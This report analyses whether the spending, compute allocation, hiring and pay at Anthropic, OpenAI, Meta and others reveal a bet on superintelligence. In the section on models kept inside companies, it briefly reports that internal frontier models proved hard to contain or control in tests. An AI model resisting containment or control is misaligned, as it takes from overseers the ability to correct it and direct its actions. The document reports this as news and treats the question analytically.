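Anthropic would reach $122 billion in the first year if its quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third. Its quarterly growth rate could slow from 47% to 16% by the end of that year. For 2027 to 2030 it would need about three times its present revenue, roughly Microsoft's revenue in its 2022 financial year. The last row is low only because Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of the contracts it would need by then.

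This calculation is rough because not all the obligations are for compute, and Anthropic will also buy capacity that it has not yet contracted for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments that the total does not include.

Cape Fear Advisors sets out two paths for the next four quarters. If Anthropic kept growing at the third quarter's rate, its revenue would be $193.6 billion and the obligations would use up 37% of it. On the slower path, revenue would be $81.7 billion and the obligations would use up 87%.

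These sums don't require superintelligence. Anthropic could triple its revenue in a few years by adding customers, or if its existing customers used Claude more. That would be hard for most companies, but Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in the year to September, from customers who mostly buy help with coding and office work.

Revenue could also fall quickly. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little notice, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers (Kahn, 2026). Price cuts and discounts already cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Keeping customers probably means keeping up with rival models, so a company with an AI-services strategy would also have to spend heavily on research.

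Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows what it will earn. He said it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. If so, Anthropic chose contracts it could pay for in a bad case, and superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in that case. But Amodei said this before Anthropic signed with SpaceX, and it is also what an investor would want to hear.

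Anthropic's own data centre programme, Anthropic Direct, fits his account. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company secures buildings early and delays ordering chips until it has a clearer idea of what it needs. A lab certain that superintelligence was two years away would have less reason to wait.

### The contract with SpaceX

Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX was much easier to leave. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). According to SpaceX's prospectus that month, which Willison (2026) quoted, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The final version in June added that neither side could give notice in the first three months.

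Those terms are out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that the price will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December, and that the total is now as much as $120.5 billion. The 90-day clause remains, but Anthropic cannot use it until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

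Anthropic could therefore exit both by the end of May 2027. Even if it paid the full rate from October, it would have spent less than $25 billion by then, about a fifth of the headline total. The deal is good evidence that Anthropic needs machines now, but poor evidence about its plans for 2029.

In June, SpaceX was renting about 325,000 Nvidia chips to a competitor. Musk might be expected to keep those chips for xAI if he is confident that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. But SpaceX still trains its own Grok models on part of the same site, and Musk wrote that SpaceX requested the short rental term, so it can take the machines back. Meanwhile, it earns a lot from selling AI services. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

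### OpenAI's changing total

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders rely on its statements and on leaks. In January 2025, the company announced Stargate, a data centre project with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that was to cost $500 billion over four years. By November, Altman was describing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. News reports presented this figure as a retreat. The Financial Times later obtained a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal, which put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030.

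| When | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500bn | Four years | $125bn |
| November 2025 | $1.4tn | Eight years | $175bn |
| February 2026 | About $600bn | To 2030 | $120bn, if counted from 2026 |
| July 2026 | About $856bn | 2026 to 2030 | $171bn |

When OpenAI lowered its planned spending from $1.4 trillion, it also shortened the period, so the yearly amount fell less than the total. By July, planned yearly spending was almost back to the November 2025 level. Stan cautions that the February figure covered compute while the July one also included infrastructure, so the rise between them may be smaller than it looks. The figures also had different audiences, since investors who feared that OpenAI was overspending would have welcomed a low figure, and a supplier negotiating a deal would have liked a high one.

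Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running OpenAI workloads by September 2025, but other parts of the project have shrunk or been delayed. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio, then cut this to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The smaller guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 of the planned 8 gigawatts (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). The amount per gigawatt is about the same, so Nvidia seems to have backed about half the campus and left itself free to decide on the rest later.

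AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in contracts that OpenAI has signed, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of these contracts have no published cancellation terms, unlike Anthropic's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how binding they are, from letters of intent to take-or-pay contracts, and the total could represent a huge gamble or a set of options.

OpenAI's July presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026, or growth of about 77% a year. That would be more revenue than Microsoft had in 2025. But Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, so OpenAI could believe the forecast without expecting superintelligence.

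### Three explanations for the spending

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, concluded that "nothing short of AGI" would justify companies' plans for data centres drawing 100 or even 250 gigawatts. ChatGPT was then earning about $12 billion a year and Anthropic about $5 billion. Cahn was surprised that companies were making these plans while well-known researchers were pushing back their predicted dates for AGI.

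His premises are weaker now. Anthropic alone earns about four times what the two companies earned together when he wrote, and Todd's scoring showed that most forecasters had expected too little progress. But planned spending has also grown, so his question is still open.

Suppose the four largest spenders kept up $730 billion a year on assets that last six years. They would eventually have to write off $730 billion every year, and to cover electricity, staff and profit as well, they might need roughly $1 trillion a year in extra sales. One reader who replied to Cahn guessed that ordinary AI agents could raise world output by 3% and cut wage bills by 1%. On those figures, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year, and AI companies and their suppliers would have to keep about a quarter of it. That is a large share, because competition usually passes most of such gains on to customers. Earning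 that much would not require AGI, though, and some of the capital spending is for things like Amazon's warehouses.

Cahn also made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were mainly trying to get customers to adopt existing AI. He named Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave as the ones betting on AGI. Amazon and Microsoft now expect to spend more than Meta, so the size of a company's budget is a bad guide to whether it is betting on AGI.

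In an earlier essay, Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn offered a defensive explanation. He imagined the owner of the world's only AI company, who knew that AI would matter as much as the internet. That person would build slowly, because chips and cooling systems keep changing and early data centres go out of date. Real companies hurry because their rivals do. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were defending a cloud market worth $250 billion a year, and when one increased its spending, the others had a reason to match it before land and power ran out. Overbuilding could then be rational for companies rich enough to survive the losses.

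If Cahn was right about the arms race, a spending cut by one company should make it easier for the others to cut. This is still untested, since Microsoft's small reduction in October came from late deliveries. Until a large company deliberately slows its spending, the arms-race explanation will be hard to separate from the others.

The third explanation is ordinary demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as strong at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX told regulators in June that, because of a shortage, it could easily find other users for the machines if Anthropic left. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and it partly blamed this for its operating loss. The higher prices suggest that Anthropic needed the compute immediately, since buyers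 rarely pay extra for fast delivery otherwise.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in compute contracts counted by AIStockWire, and all of Oracle's $300 billion comes from OpenAI. A cloud company that says it is building for its customers may be sincerely following an AI-services strategy, while its largest customers are spending investors' money on something more ambitious. How the labs divide their computing power between research and serving customers is therefore better evidence of their strategy than the suppliers' capital spending.

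### Meta without a cloud business

Meta's spending is easier to interpret than the other three companies' because Meta has had no large cloud business to fall back on. The midpoint of its capex forecast, $140 billion, is 54% of its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $258 billion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capex in the quarter nearly doubled from a year earlier. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, fell to minus $2.12 billion.

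The earlier worked example put the chance of rising capex at 95% under a superintelligence strategy and 85% under an AI-services strategy, so rising capex increased the probability of a superintelligence strategy only from 50% to about 53%. For a company with no cloud customers, 50% might be a better guess than 85% for the AI-services figure. Rising capex would then increase that probability from 50% to about 66%.

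Meta still has ordinary uses for the machines. It relies on AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and its advertising revenue rose 26% in the quarter. It may also be spending because it fears that people will spend their time with another company's assistant.

Investors have not clearly rewarded the spending. On 21 October Meta raised the bottom of its spending forecast by $5 billion. Its shares rose by as much as 7% after the results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). By the next morning they were down 3%. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the fall to the spending. Alphabet's shares dipped and Microsoft's held steady.

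The same results included an $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states, and Meta faced a new $25 billion ruling in New Mexico, so the share price is a poor measure of what investors thought about AI. The price still counts slightly against the financing explanation, under which promises of greater spending should have raised it.

However, Meta increasingly needs outside money. It plans a new class of non-voting shares that would raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control. While advertising paid for everything, he could largely ignore shareholders who disliked his plans. Once Meta has to sell new shares, he has more reason to keep investors excited about superintelligence, so his statements about it become somewhat weaker evidence of Meta's strategy.

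### Whose money is at risk?

Spending is a costly signal only from whoever loses the money if the plan fails, and much of this money is not the lab's own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom could provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's shareholders, compute suppliers and customers. For Anthropic Direct, outside partners find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computers for $125.2 billion over five years.

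In another arrangement, a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the leasing company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If the lease payments stopped, the lenders could turn to Broadcom for most of their money.

A hypothetical deal shows how outside financing weakens the signal from a chip order. Halden AI orders $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker buys $3 billion of Halden's shares, a bank lends Halden $5 billion with a guarantee from the chipmaker, and Halden puts in $2 billion of its own. The plan fails, Halden goes bankrupt, and the bank sells the chips for $4 billion.

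| Who | Loss |
|---|---|
| Halden's earlier investors | $2bn |
| Chipmaker, on its shares | $3bn |
| Chipmaker, on its guarantee | $1bn |
| Bank | Nothing |

Halden risked $2 billion to place a $10 billion order. The chipmaker lost $4 billion, but if the chips cost $4 billion to make, it earned $6 billion on the sale and came out $2 billion ahead. Neither company needed to believe strongly in superintelligence to sign. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Such deals are not necessarily improper, and a supplier may understand a lab's prospects better than a bank does.

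Nvidia's part in OpenAI's plans has the same structure. It owns $30 billion of OpenAI, sells chips for its data centres, and has guaranteed part of the cost of one. OpenAI expects to spend $856 billion by the end of 2030 but to run short of cash by only $278 billion, partly because partners finance much of the building and revenue covers some of the rest. The smaller figure is therefore a better starting point for estimating how much OpenAI itself has staked.

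The largest companies have more of their own money at stake, though Cahn noted in 2025 that debt was fuelling construction by companies other than Microsoft and Amazon. When labs, suppliers and lenders depend on one another's money, a loss at one can spread to the others. Outsiders then struggle to tell who would bear the loss, and therefore whose confidence the spending reflects.

Lenders may also decide how much the labs can build. In October Musk wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. Musk has an interest in the claim, since SpaceX competes with the smaller cloud companies that depend on borrowing. Anthropic has also warned investors that suppliers unable to borrow might deliver late or not at all. Its agreement with one supplier, Lambda, includes $34.9 billion that ends if Lambda cannot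 secure a lease on its building. If several such deals collapsed, Anthropic's commitments would fall by tens of billions of dollars without any change in its strategy.

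## Is the computing power used to build stronger AI or to serve customers?

Selling AI to millions of people and trying to build superintelligence both take a great many chips, but the two strategies divide them differently. A company focused on AI services uses chips to answer customers' questions because that earns money now, and it gives chips to research only to the extent that the research will improve later sales. A company focused on superintelligence puts research first and serves customers mainly to fund it.

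Suppliers' spending totals do not show how much compute goes to building stronger AI and how much to serving customers. They also include a lot of compute that no leading lab uses, because much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

### The best available figures

The oldest detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI drew on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on serving customers, plus $1 billion on research compute whose cost OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI estimated total research and development compute at about $5 billion, which is more than the reported $4 billion for training and research, probably because it counted the research compute in the year OpenAI used it. By this estimate, research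 and training took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending and serving customers took 26%.

Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. Experiments that make ChatGPT cheaper to run and experiments that make a model smarter both count as research and development, so even an exact split between research and serving customers would not show what the research was for.

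Two other estimates allow a rough calculation for 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI earned $6 billion between August and December of that year and spent $4 billion on serving. Epoch reached the $4 billion by assuming that serving costs rose and fell with revenue. Cape Fear Advisors reports OpenAI's revenue for the whole year as $13.07 billion. Under the same assumption, serving cost OpenAI about $8.7 billion in 2025:

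$4bn × 13.07 ÷ 6 ≈ $8.7bn

Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and development in 2025, or about half of its total compute spending of nearly $18 billion. That total fits a separate Epoch AI figure, which puts OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending of about $50 billion at roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI's research share thus seems to have fallen from about three quarters to about half in a year. But the drop does not suggest that OpenAI had lost interest in stronger AI, since its research spending nearly doubled. The share fell only because spending on serving customers grew almost fivefold.

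For Anthropic, outsiders can now use its IPO filing. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving Claude's customers.

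For comparison, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates how a leading lab would divide its compute once AI does most of its research. About 35% would go to experiments, 20% to generating training data, 5–10% to running the AI systems that do the research, and about 20% each to training runs and outside customers.

| Lab and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
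| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 51% | About 49% | A projection and the calculation above |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than half | Less than a third | Prospectus |
| Imagined lab with automated research, 2027 | About 80% | About 20% | AI 2027's forecast |

Anthropic is nearer to the imagined lab than OpenAI was in 2025. But these percentages are shares of money, and the price of compute varies. Suppose Halden AI buys 60 units of compute for research under long contracts at $1 each, then rents 20 units at short notice for customers at $2 each. Research takes 60% of the money but 75% of the compute. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, when its total compute bill was $9.863 billion according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. Estimating from these costs how Anthropic split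 its compute between research and customers that quarter would require knowing which work the short-term machines did.

### Customers pay for research

Serving customers and doing research compete for chips, but they also support each other. Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion. By Downing's split, serving customers cost less than $3 billion of that, leaving more than $13 billion for research, staff and everything else. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

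OpenAI's revenue from customers did not cover its research costs in 2025. Between August and December, it had $2 billion left after paying to serve customers, and that money also had to cover staff and marketing. Research compute at $9 billion a year would have cost about $3.75 billion over the same five months. Investors made up the difference. OpenAI's operating loss for the year was $20.92 billion.

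Anthropic's research spending costs its owners money they could have kept, whereas spending a new investor's money does not. But a company whose strategy was to sell AI services would also spend heavily on research to keep its customers. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

That weakens the earlier worked example, which assumed that 80% of companies with a superintelligence strategy would put most of their compute into research, against 20% of those with a services strategy. The 20% looks too low for a young company whose products go out of date within months. If it were 50%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6 instead of 4, and this evidence would raise the probability of a superintelligence strategy from 50% to about 62%, not 80%. Research's share of compute would become more informative if Anthropic's growth slowed and it still put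 most of its compute into research, because a services company would then be under pressure to cut research back.

### Zuckerberg's call

Google and Meta do not publish a comparable split. Both use AI chips for services such as search or advertising, and Google also rents chips to cloud customers, so outsiders cannot even be sure how much compute their AI labs have.

Zuckerberg argued in his August essay that the "significant majority" of AI's intelligence must work on goals that people set, with enough left for recursive self-improvement "to remain competitive". The technology newsletter Sources described his answer to this trade-off as building enough computing capacity for companies to do both.

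Zuckerberg gave no percentage, date or means of checking the condition. Tech Policy Press objects that the companies themselves would decide how to allocate the compute. The condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because he applied it to Meta, other labs and cloud companies collectively. Suppose cloud companies have 60 units of compute and use all of it for customers, while the labs have 40 and use 30 of those for AI that improves itself. Then 70% of the total would still go to people's goals, even though the labs used three quarters of their own compute for self-improvement. It is also unclear whether a Meta researcher training a stronger model would count as a person pursuing a goal.

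The call fits the name Superintelligence Labs if "superintelligence" means what Zuckerberg usually means, a personal assistant for everyone. When he first set out that vision, Fortune (2025) noted that it matched what Meta had always built, products that hold people's attention and sell more advertising. If the word means AI far beyond human ability, the name and the call are harder to reconcile, but Meta is so large that they could still be consistent. A tenth of its expected capex for 2026 would be $14 billion, more than the $9 billion projected for OpenAI's total research compute in 2025. The comparison is loose because capex buys machines that last for years, but it shows that a minority of Meta's compute could support a serious attempt at superintelligence.

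Wang, who runs the lab, has presented Zuckerberg's call as a safety measure. Lichtenberg reports that Wang wrote in November that models would be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". After an angry response, Wang said this path was not inevitable, citing the call and Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months. The delay is better evidence of restraint than the call, because Meta lost time on a product it wanted to sell, while the call has not yet required it to give up anything.

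### Would a company expecting superintelligence sell advertisements?

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, and began letting users buy goods inside ChatGPT. Early in 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Critics saw these products as a sign that OpenAI did not believe its own forecasts. They argued that if it expected to build something worth trillions of dollars within a few years, it would not use scarce chips and engineers for shopping and short videos.

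Supporters can reply that revenue funds training. Suppose Halden needs $1 billion and six months to add advertisements to its chatbot, which then bring in $4 billion a year. Even a chief executive certain that superintelligence would arrive in three years would add them, because the profit would buy research chips well before then. Altman made a similar connection when he defended buying compute far ahead of revenue, which works only while somebody is willing to pay. Users also supply conversations and ratings that can help train later models.

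A company may also hedge. If Halden's leaders think there is a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2030, they should still prepare for the 70% chance that they will need an ordinary business. The critics' argument therefore works only against a company that claims to be nearly certain, and most executives don't claim that in their statements.

The products also differ in how much computing power they take from research. Showing advertisements beside an answer ChatGPT would have given anyway needs few extra chips, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Making video takes a lot of computing power, and a free video app brings in little money while using chips that researchers could have had. Sora was the critics' best example, but in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting the app down, which freed chips for other work. That counts against the idea that OpenAI had settled into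 being a consumer entertainment company, though a company focused on selling coding tools would have made the same choice.

### AI that does AI research

A lab pursuing superintelligence would want AI to take over the lab's research as soon as possible. But every software company wants its programmers to work faster, so a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of such a plan. Evidence that AI has sped up research would be more useful, and the leading labs have given different accounts of that.

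Google DeepMind was the most cautious. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the lab's October report, which found no significant speed-up in its progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited the Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

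In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. He was using the looser sense of the term, in which AI helps people build its successors, and the report was about the rate of progress. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. A lab can also release models more often without each year's improvement getting larger.

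AI could write most of a lab's code without speeding up research much. Suppose researchers spend 30% of a project writing code and 70% running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI made the coding ten times faster, the project would take 73% as long, so research would go about 1.4 times as fast. The larger delay would be the experiments, which need chips. This is consistent with Wang's list of remaining obstacles, which included experimentation but not intelligence, and with the AI 2027 forecast, which gives experiments several times as much compute as the AI researchers who design them. A lab serious about self-improvement would therefore put its chips into experiments, so its use of chips would be much better evidence of its strategy than its share of AI-written code.

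Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence of what Google DeepMind is doing than the October report. He made it in an interview and gave no measurement, while the report included figures that made the lab look less advanced than its rivals. As in the cheap-talk model, a speaker who wants to impress investors is more believable when playing things down. But Google might also want to reassure governments, and so have a reason to understate the effect.

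OpenAI has gone further than Google by announcing an automated research intern, but useless experiments would also raise the figure OpenAI gave for its agents' work.

Anthropic made its strongest statement in its amended prospectus of 2 November, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, compares with the version filed a week earlier. Anthropic added that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on which safety measures its models need. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it would bring extra safety requirements.

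This is better evidence than an executive's essay. The word "may" protects Anthropic if the speed-up doesn't happen, but not if it never made the internal estimates. The warning also exposes Anthropic to criticism if it reaches the threshold and doesn't follow its own rules. The estimates could still be wrong, and some investors would have read the warning as good news.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind might also be at different stages, since Anthropic was describing what it expected and Google was describing what it had measured. If Anthropic's estimates are right, its measurements should show a clear speed-up within months.

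### Models that stay inside the company

The models a lab chooses not to sell might also reveal its priorities. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

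A company that mainly wants to reach superintelligence loses less by withholding a model, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, than one that depends on selling AI services. Withholding a model also keeps rivals from copying it. But labs have ordinary reasons to withhold a model too, since it may be unsafe, unfinished, or so expensive to run that customers would not pay for it. Some gap between internal and public models is unavoidable, because every model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it.

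How the lab uses the model in the meantime is more informative. Suppose Halden withholds a model because it is dangerous. If its staff use the model only for safety tests, Halden loses both sales and research progress, as one would expect from a company that is really worried. If they run 10,000 copies of it to design the next model, Halden loses only the sales. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days, which gives up some of that research benefit, but afterwards it could use the model for that research without ever releasing it.

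Zuckerberg has called it "the most dangerous scenario" when leading labs keep powerful models for themselves, because nobody else's AI could then check theirs. He also has a commercial reason to object. In the same essay, he defends distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, and a company trying to catch up cannot distill a model it is unable to use. Meta sometimes holds models back too, as it did when it delayed Muse for months, which makes its position less convincing.

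## What do hiring, pay and resignations at US labs show?

Outsiders can see much of Meta's hiring because well-known researchers announce their moves, but they can't see how the company divides its chips. Hiring shows what kind of work a company wants done. Staff know more than outsiders about whether that work matches the company's speeches, and some of them talk to reporters or resign.

### Meta's recruits and what it offered them

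In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares AI training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. Soon afterwards, a memo from Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and named 11 key recruits, according to 凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026).

The pay Meta offered is less certain than the price of its Scale stake. Altman said publicly that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He was losing people to Meta at the time, so he had a reason to make its methods sound excessive. Meta replied that only a few leadership jobs came with total packages of about $100 million. CFO Dive (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had hired more than 50 people for its AI push, with some offers reaching $100 million.

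The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. According to *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), which also relays the Journal's reporting, it could have been worth $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a sharp rise in the share price. Tulloch turned it down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount. Meta's own statements confirm only that pay is rising. Meta (2025) told investors that pay, particularly for AI specialists, would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure.

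Meta soon split the new organisation into four teams, according to Security Careers Help. TBD Lab, under Wang, trains the largest models, and FAIR is Meta's older research group. The other two work on products and infrastructure. In August 2025 Meta paused hiring across all four except for critical jobs. *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes a memo that attributed the pause to budget planning. Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, according to Condia (2025). Axios reported that the cuts spared TBD Lab, so Meta was protecting the people who train its largest models at the expense of its older researchers. Meta would have reason to do that whether it was racing towards superintelligence or worried about falling behind.

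### How much is $100 million to Meta?

Suppose Meta hired 50 researchers at $100 million each, spread over four years:

50 × $100 million ÷ 4 = $1.25 billion a year

Paying these researchers for a year would cost Meta about 0.9% of the $140 billion midpoint of its capex forecast for 2026. Gerut puts Meta's third-quarter capex at $34.9 billion. At that rate, the company spends the equivalent of a year of their pay on data centres and equipment every three or four days.

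Even this sum probably overstates the cost, since only some offers reached $100 million and such packages usually consist largely of shares that staff earn over several years. A researcher who earned a $100 million package evenly over four years and left after 14 months would keep about $29 million.

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026. If each had cost the company $300,000 a year, the cuts would save $2.4 billion a year, nearly twice the combined pay of all 50 researchers.

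Meta's pay packages for researchers are a much weaker sign of total commitment to superintelligence than they look. A package that would change a researcher's life costs Meta very little, and a company with no interest in superintelligence could also afford it. The Scale deal cost more than eleven times as much as a year of the researchers' pay, but it also gave Meta a stake in a business.

Whom Meta hired is more informative than what it paid them. Meta already employed thousands of engineers who could improve its advertising. It paid extra for people who had built the largest models at OpenAI and Google, and it would have had little need for them if it had planned to rent its AI from a supplier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of companies with a superintelligence strategy would recruit like this, compared with 80% of those with a defensive strategy and 30% of those with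 a services strategy. The hiring would then favour a superintelligence strategy over a services one by 3 to 1, but over a defensive one by only 1.1 to 1.

The recruits' work doesn't settle the matter either. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo, led a team that produced a reasoning model, an image generator and a video generator. The last two are obviously useful to Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg in October describing the release of its newest models as progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". He uses "superintelligence" broadly enough to include an assistant that does the shopping, and in that sense his description is true.

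### Who stayed

TipRanks, citing Business Insider, reported that at least eight people left within two months of the launch of Meta's lab. Most were Meta veterans, and Meta called some turnover normal. The Financial Times reported that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, signed papers to return to OpenAI before Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist. Meta replied that Zhao had been a leader of the lab from the start. The Decoder points out that this does not contradict the Financial Times report.

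| Recruit | Joined Meta's AI effort | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | June 2025 | Still runs the lab |
| Jiahui Yu, OpenAI | Mid-2025 | Left in August 2026 to start a company |
| Ruoming Pang, Apple | Mid-2025 | Left |
| Andrew Tulloch, Thinking Machines | Late 2025 | Announced his departure in September 2026 |
| Founders of Virtue AI, a safety start-up | June 2026 | Out by early October 2026 |
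| Luke Metz, OpenAI | August 2026 | Newly arrived |

Three well-known people leaving a group of 50 or more in a year would be modest for this industry, but the true number is probably higher because less famous people leave without making the news. Why people left is mostly unknown. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch delayed leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and that his reason was unclear. Yu wrote of something crucial to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but did not say what it was.

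Meta kept attracting people as others left. Keenable's *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way* counted 32 reported moves between eight leading AI organisations from January 2025 to August 2026. Eleven were from OpenAI to Meta, the most common route, and five were from Google DeepMind to Meta. The count covers only moves among those eight, so it would miss people who, like Yu, left to found a company. The Next Web (2026) reports that five of Thinking Machines' founding group went to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI.

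*Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI early in 2026 and had moved to Meta by August. Someone who works for three labs in a year may be certain that superintelligence is coming, but his choice of employer is weak evidence of which lab is most likely to build it.

### The rest of the workforce

Star researchers are a tiny part of Meta's workforce. The company had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026). In its second-quarter results, it reported 75,472 for June 2026, but that still included about 8,000 people whose jobs it had cut in May. Without them, the total was about 67,500.

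Meta also moved people into AI work. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, describes a unit of 6,500 people where elite engineers had to label data, and a reorganisation that Meta's chief technology officer called "atrocious". The unit has far more people than the group of celebrated recruits. But labelled data also trains frontier models, so the unit's name doesn't reliably show what its work is for.

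Tangermann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff*, reports that Zuckerberg planned to replace employees with AI agents and that the plan failed in practice. If so, he was acting on his belief in the technology inside his own company, without investors watching. The failure is evidence about what the agents could do and doesn't bear on whether he was sincere.

It is hard to tell from company accounts how a lab balances research and sales. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $15.1 billion on research and development and $2.8 billion on marketing and sales, but the research figure includes pay for engineers who work on Facebook and Instagram. Sales jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic would also be ambiguous evidence of a lab's priorities, because revenue from customers funds research.

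The length of the commitment might be stronger evidence. If Halden AI expected AI to do most office work by 2029, it would use contractors or leave jobs unfilled in 2027 rather than hire 3,000 permanent support staff whom it would soon have to dismiss. A lab that hires many people for work it says AI will soon take over is either hedging or doesn't believe its own dates.

### Microsoft and the purchase of whole teams

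Microsoft built its superintelligence team differently, by hiring Mustafa Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 employees of his start-up, Inflection AI, in March 2024. It agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. That comes to about $9 million per employee, though the money went to Inflection and its investors. Britain's competition regulator treated the arrangement as a merger and cleared it.

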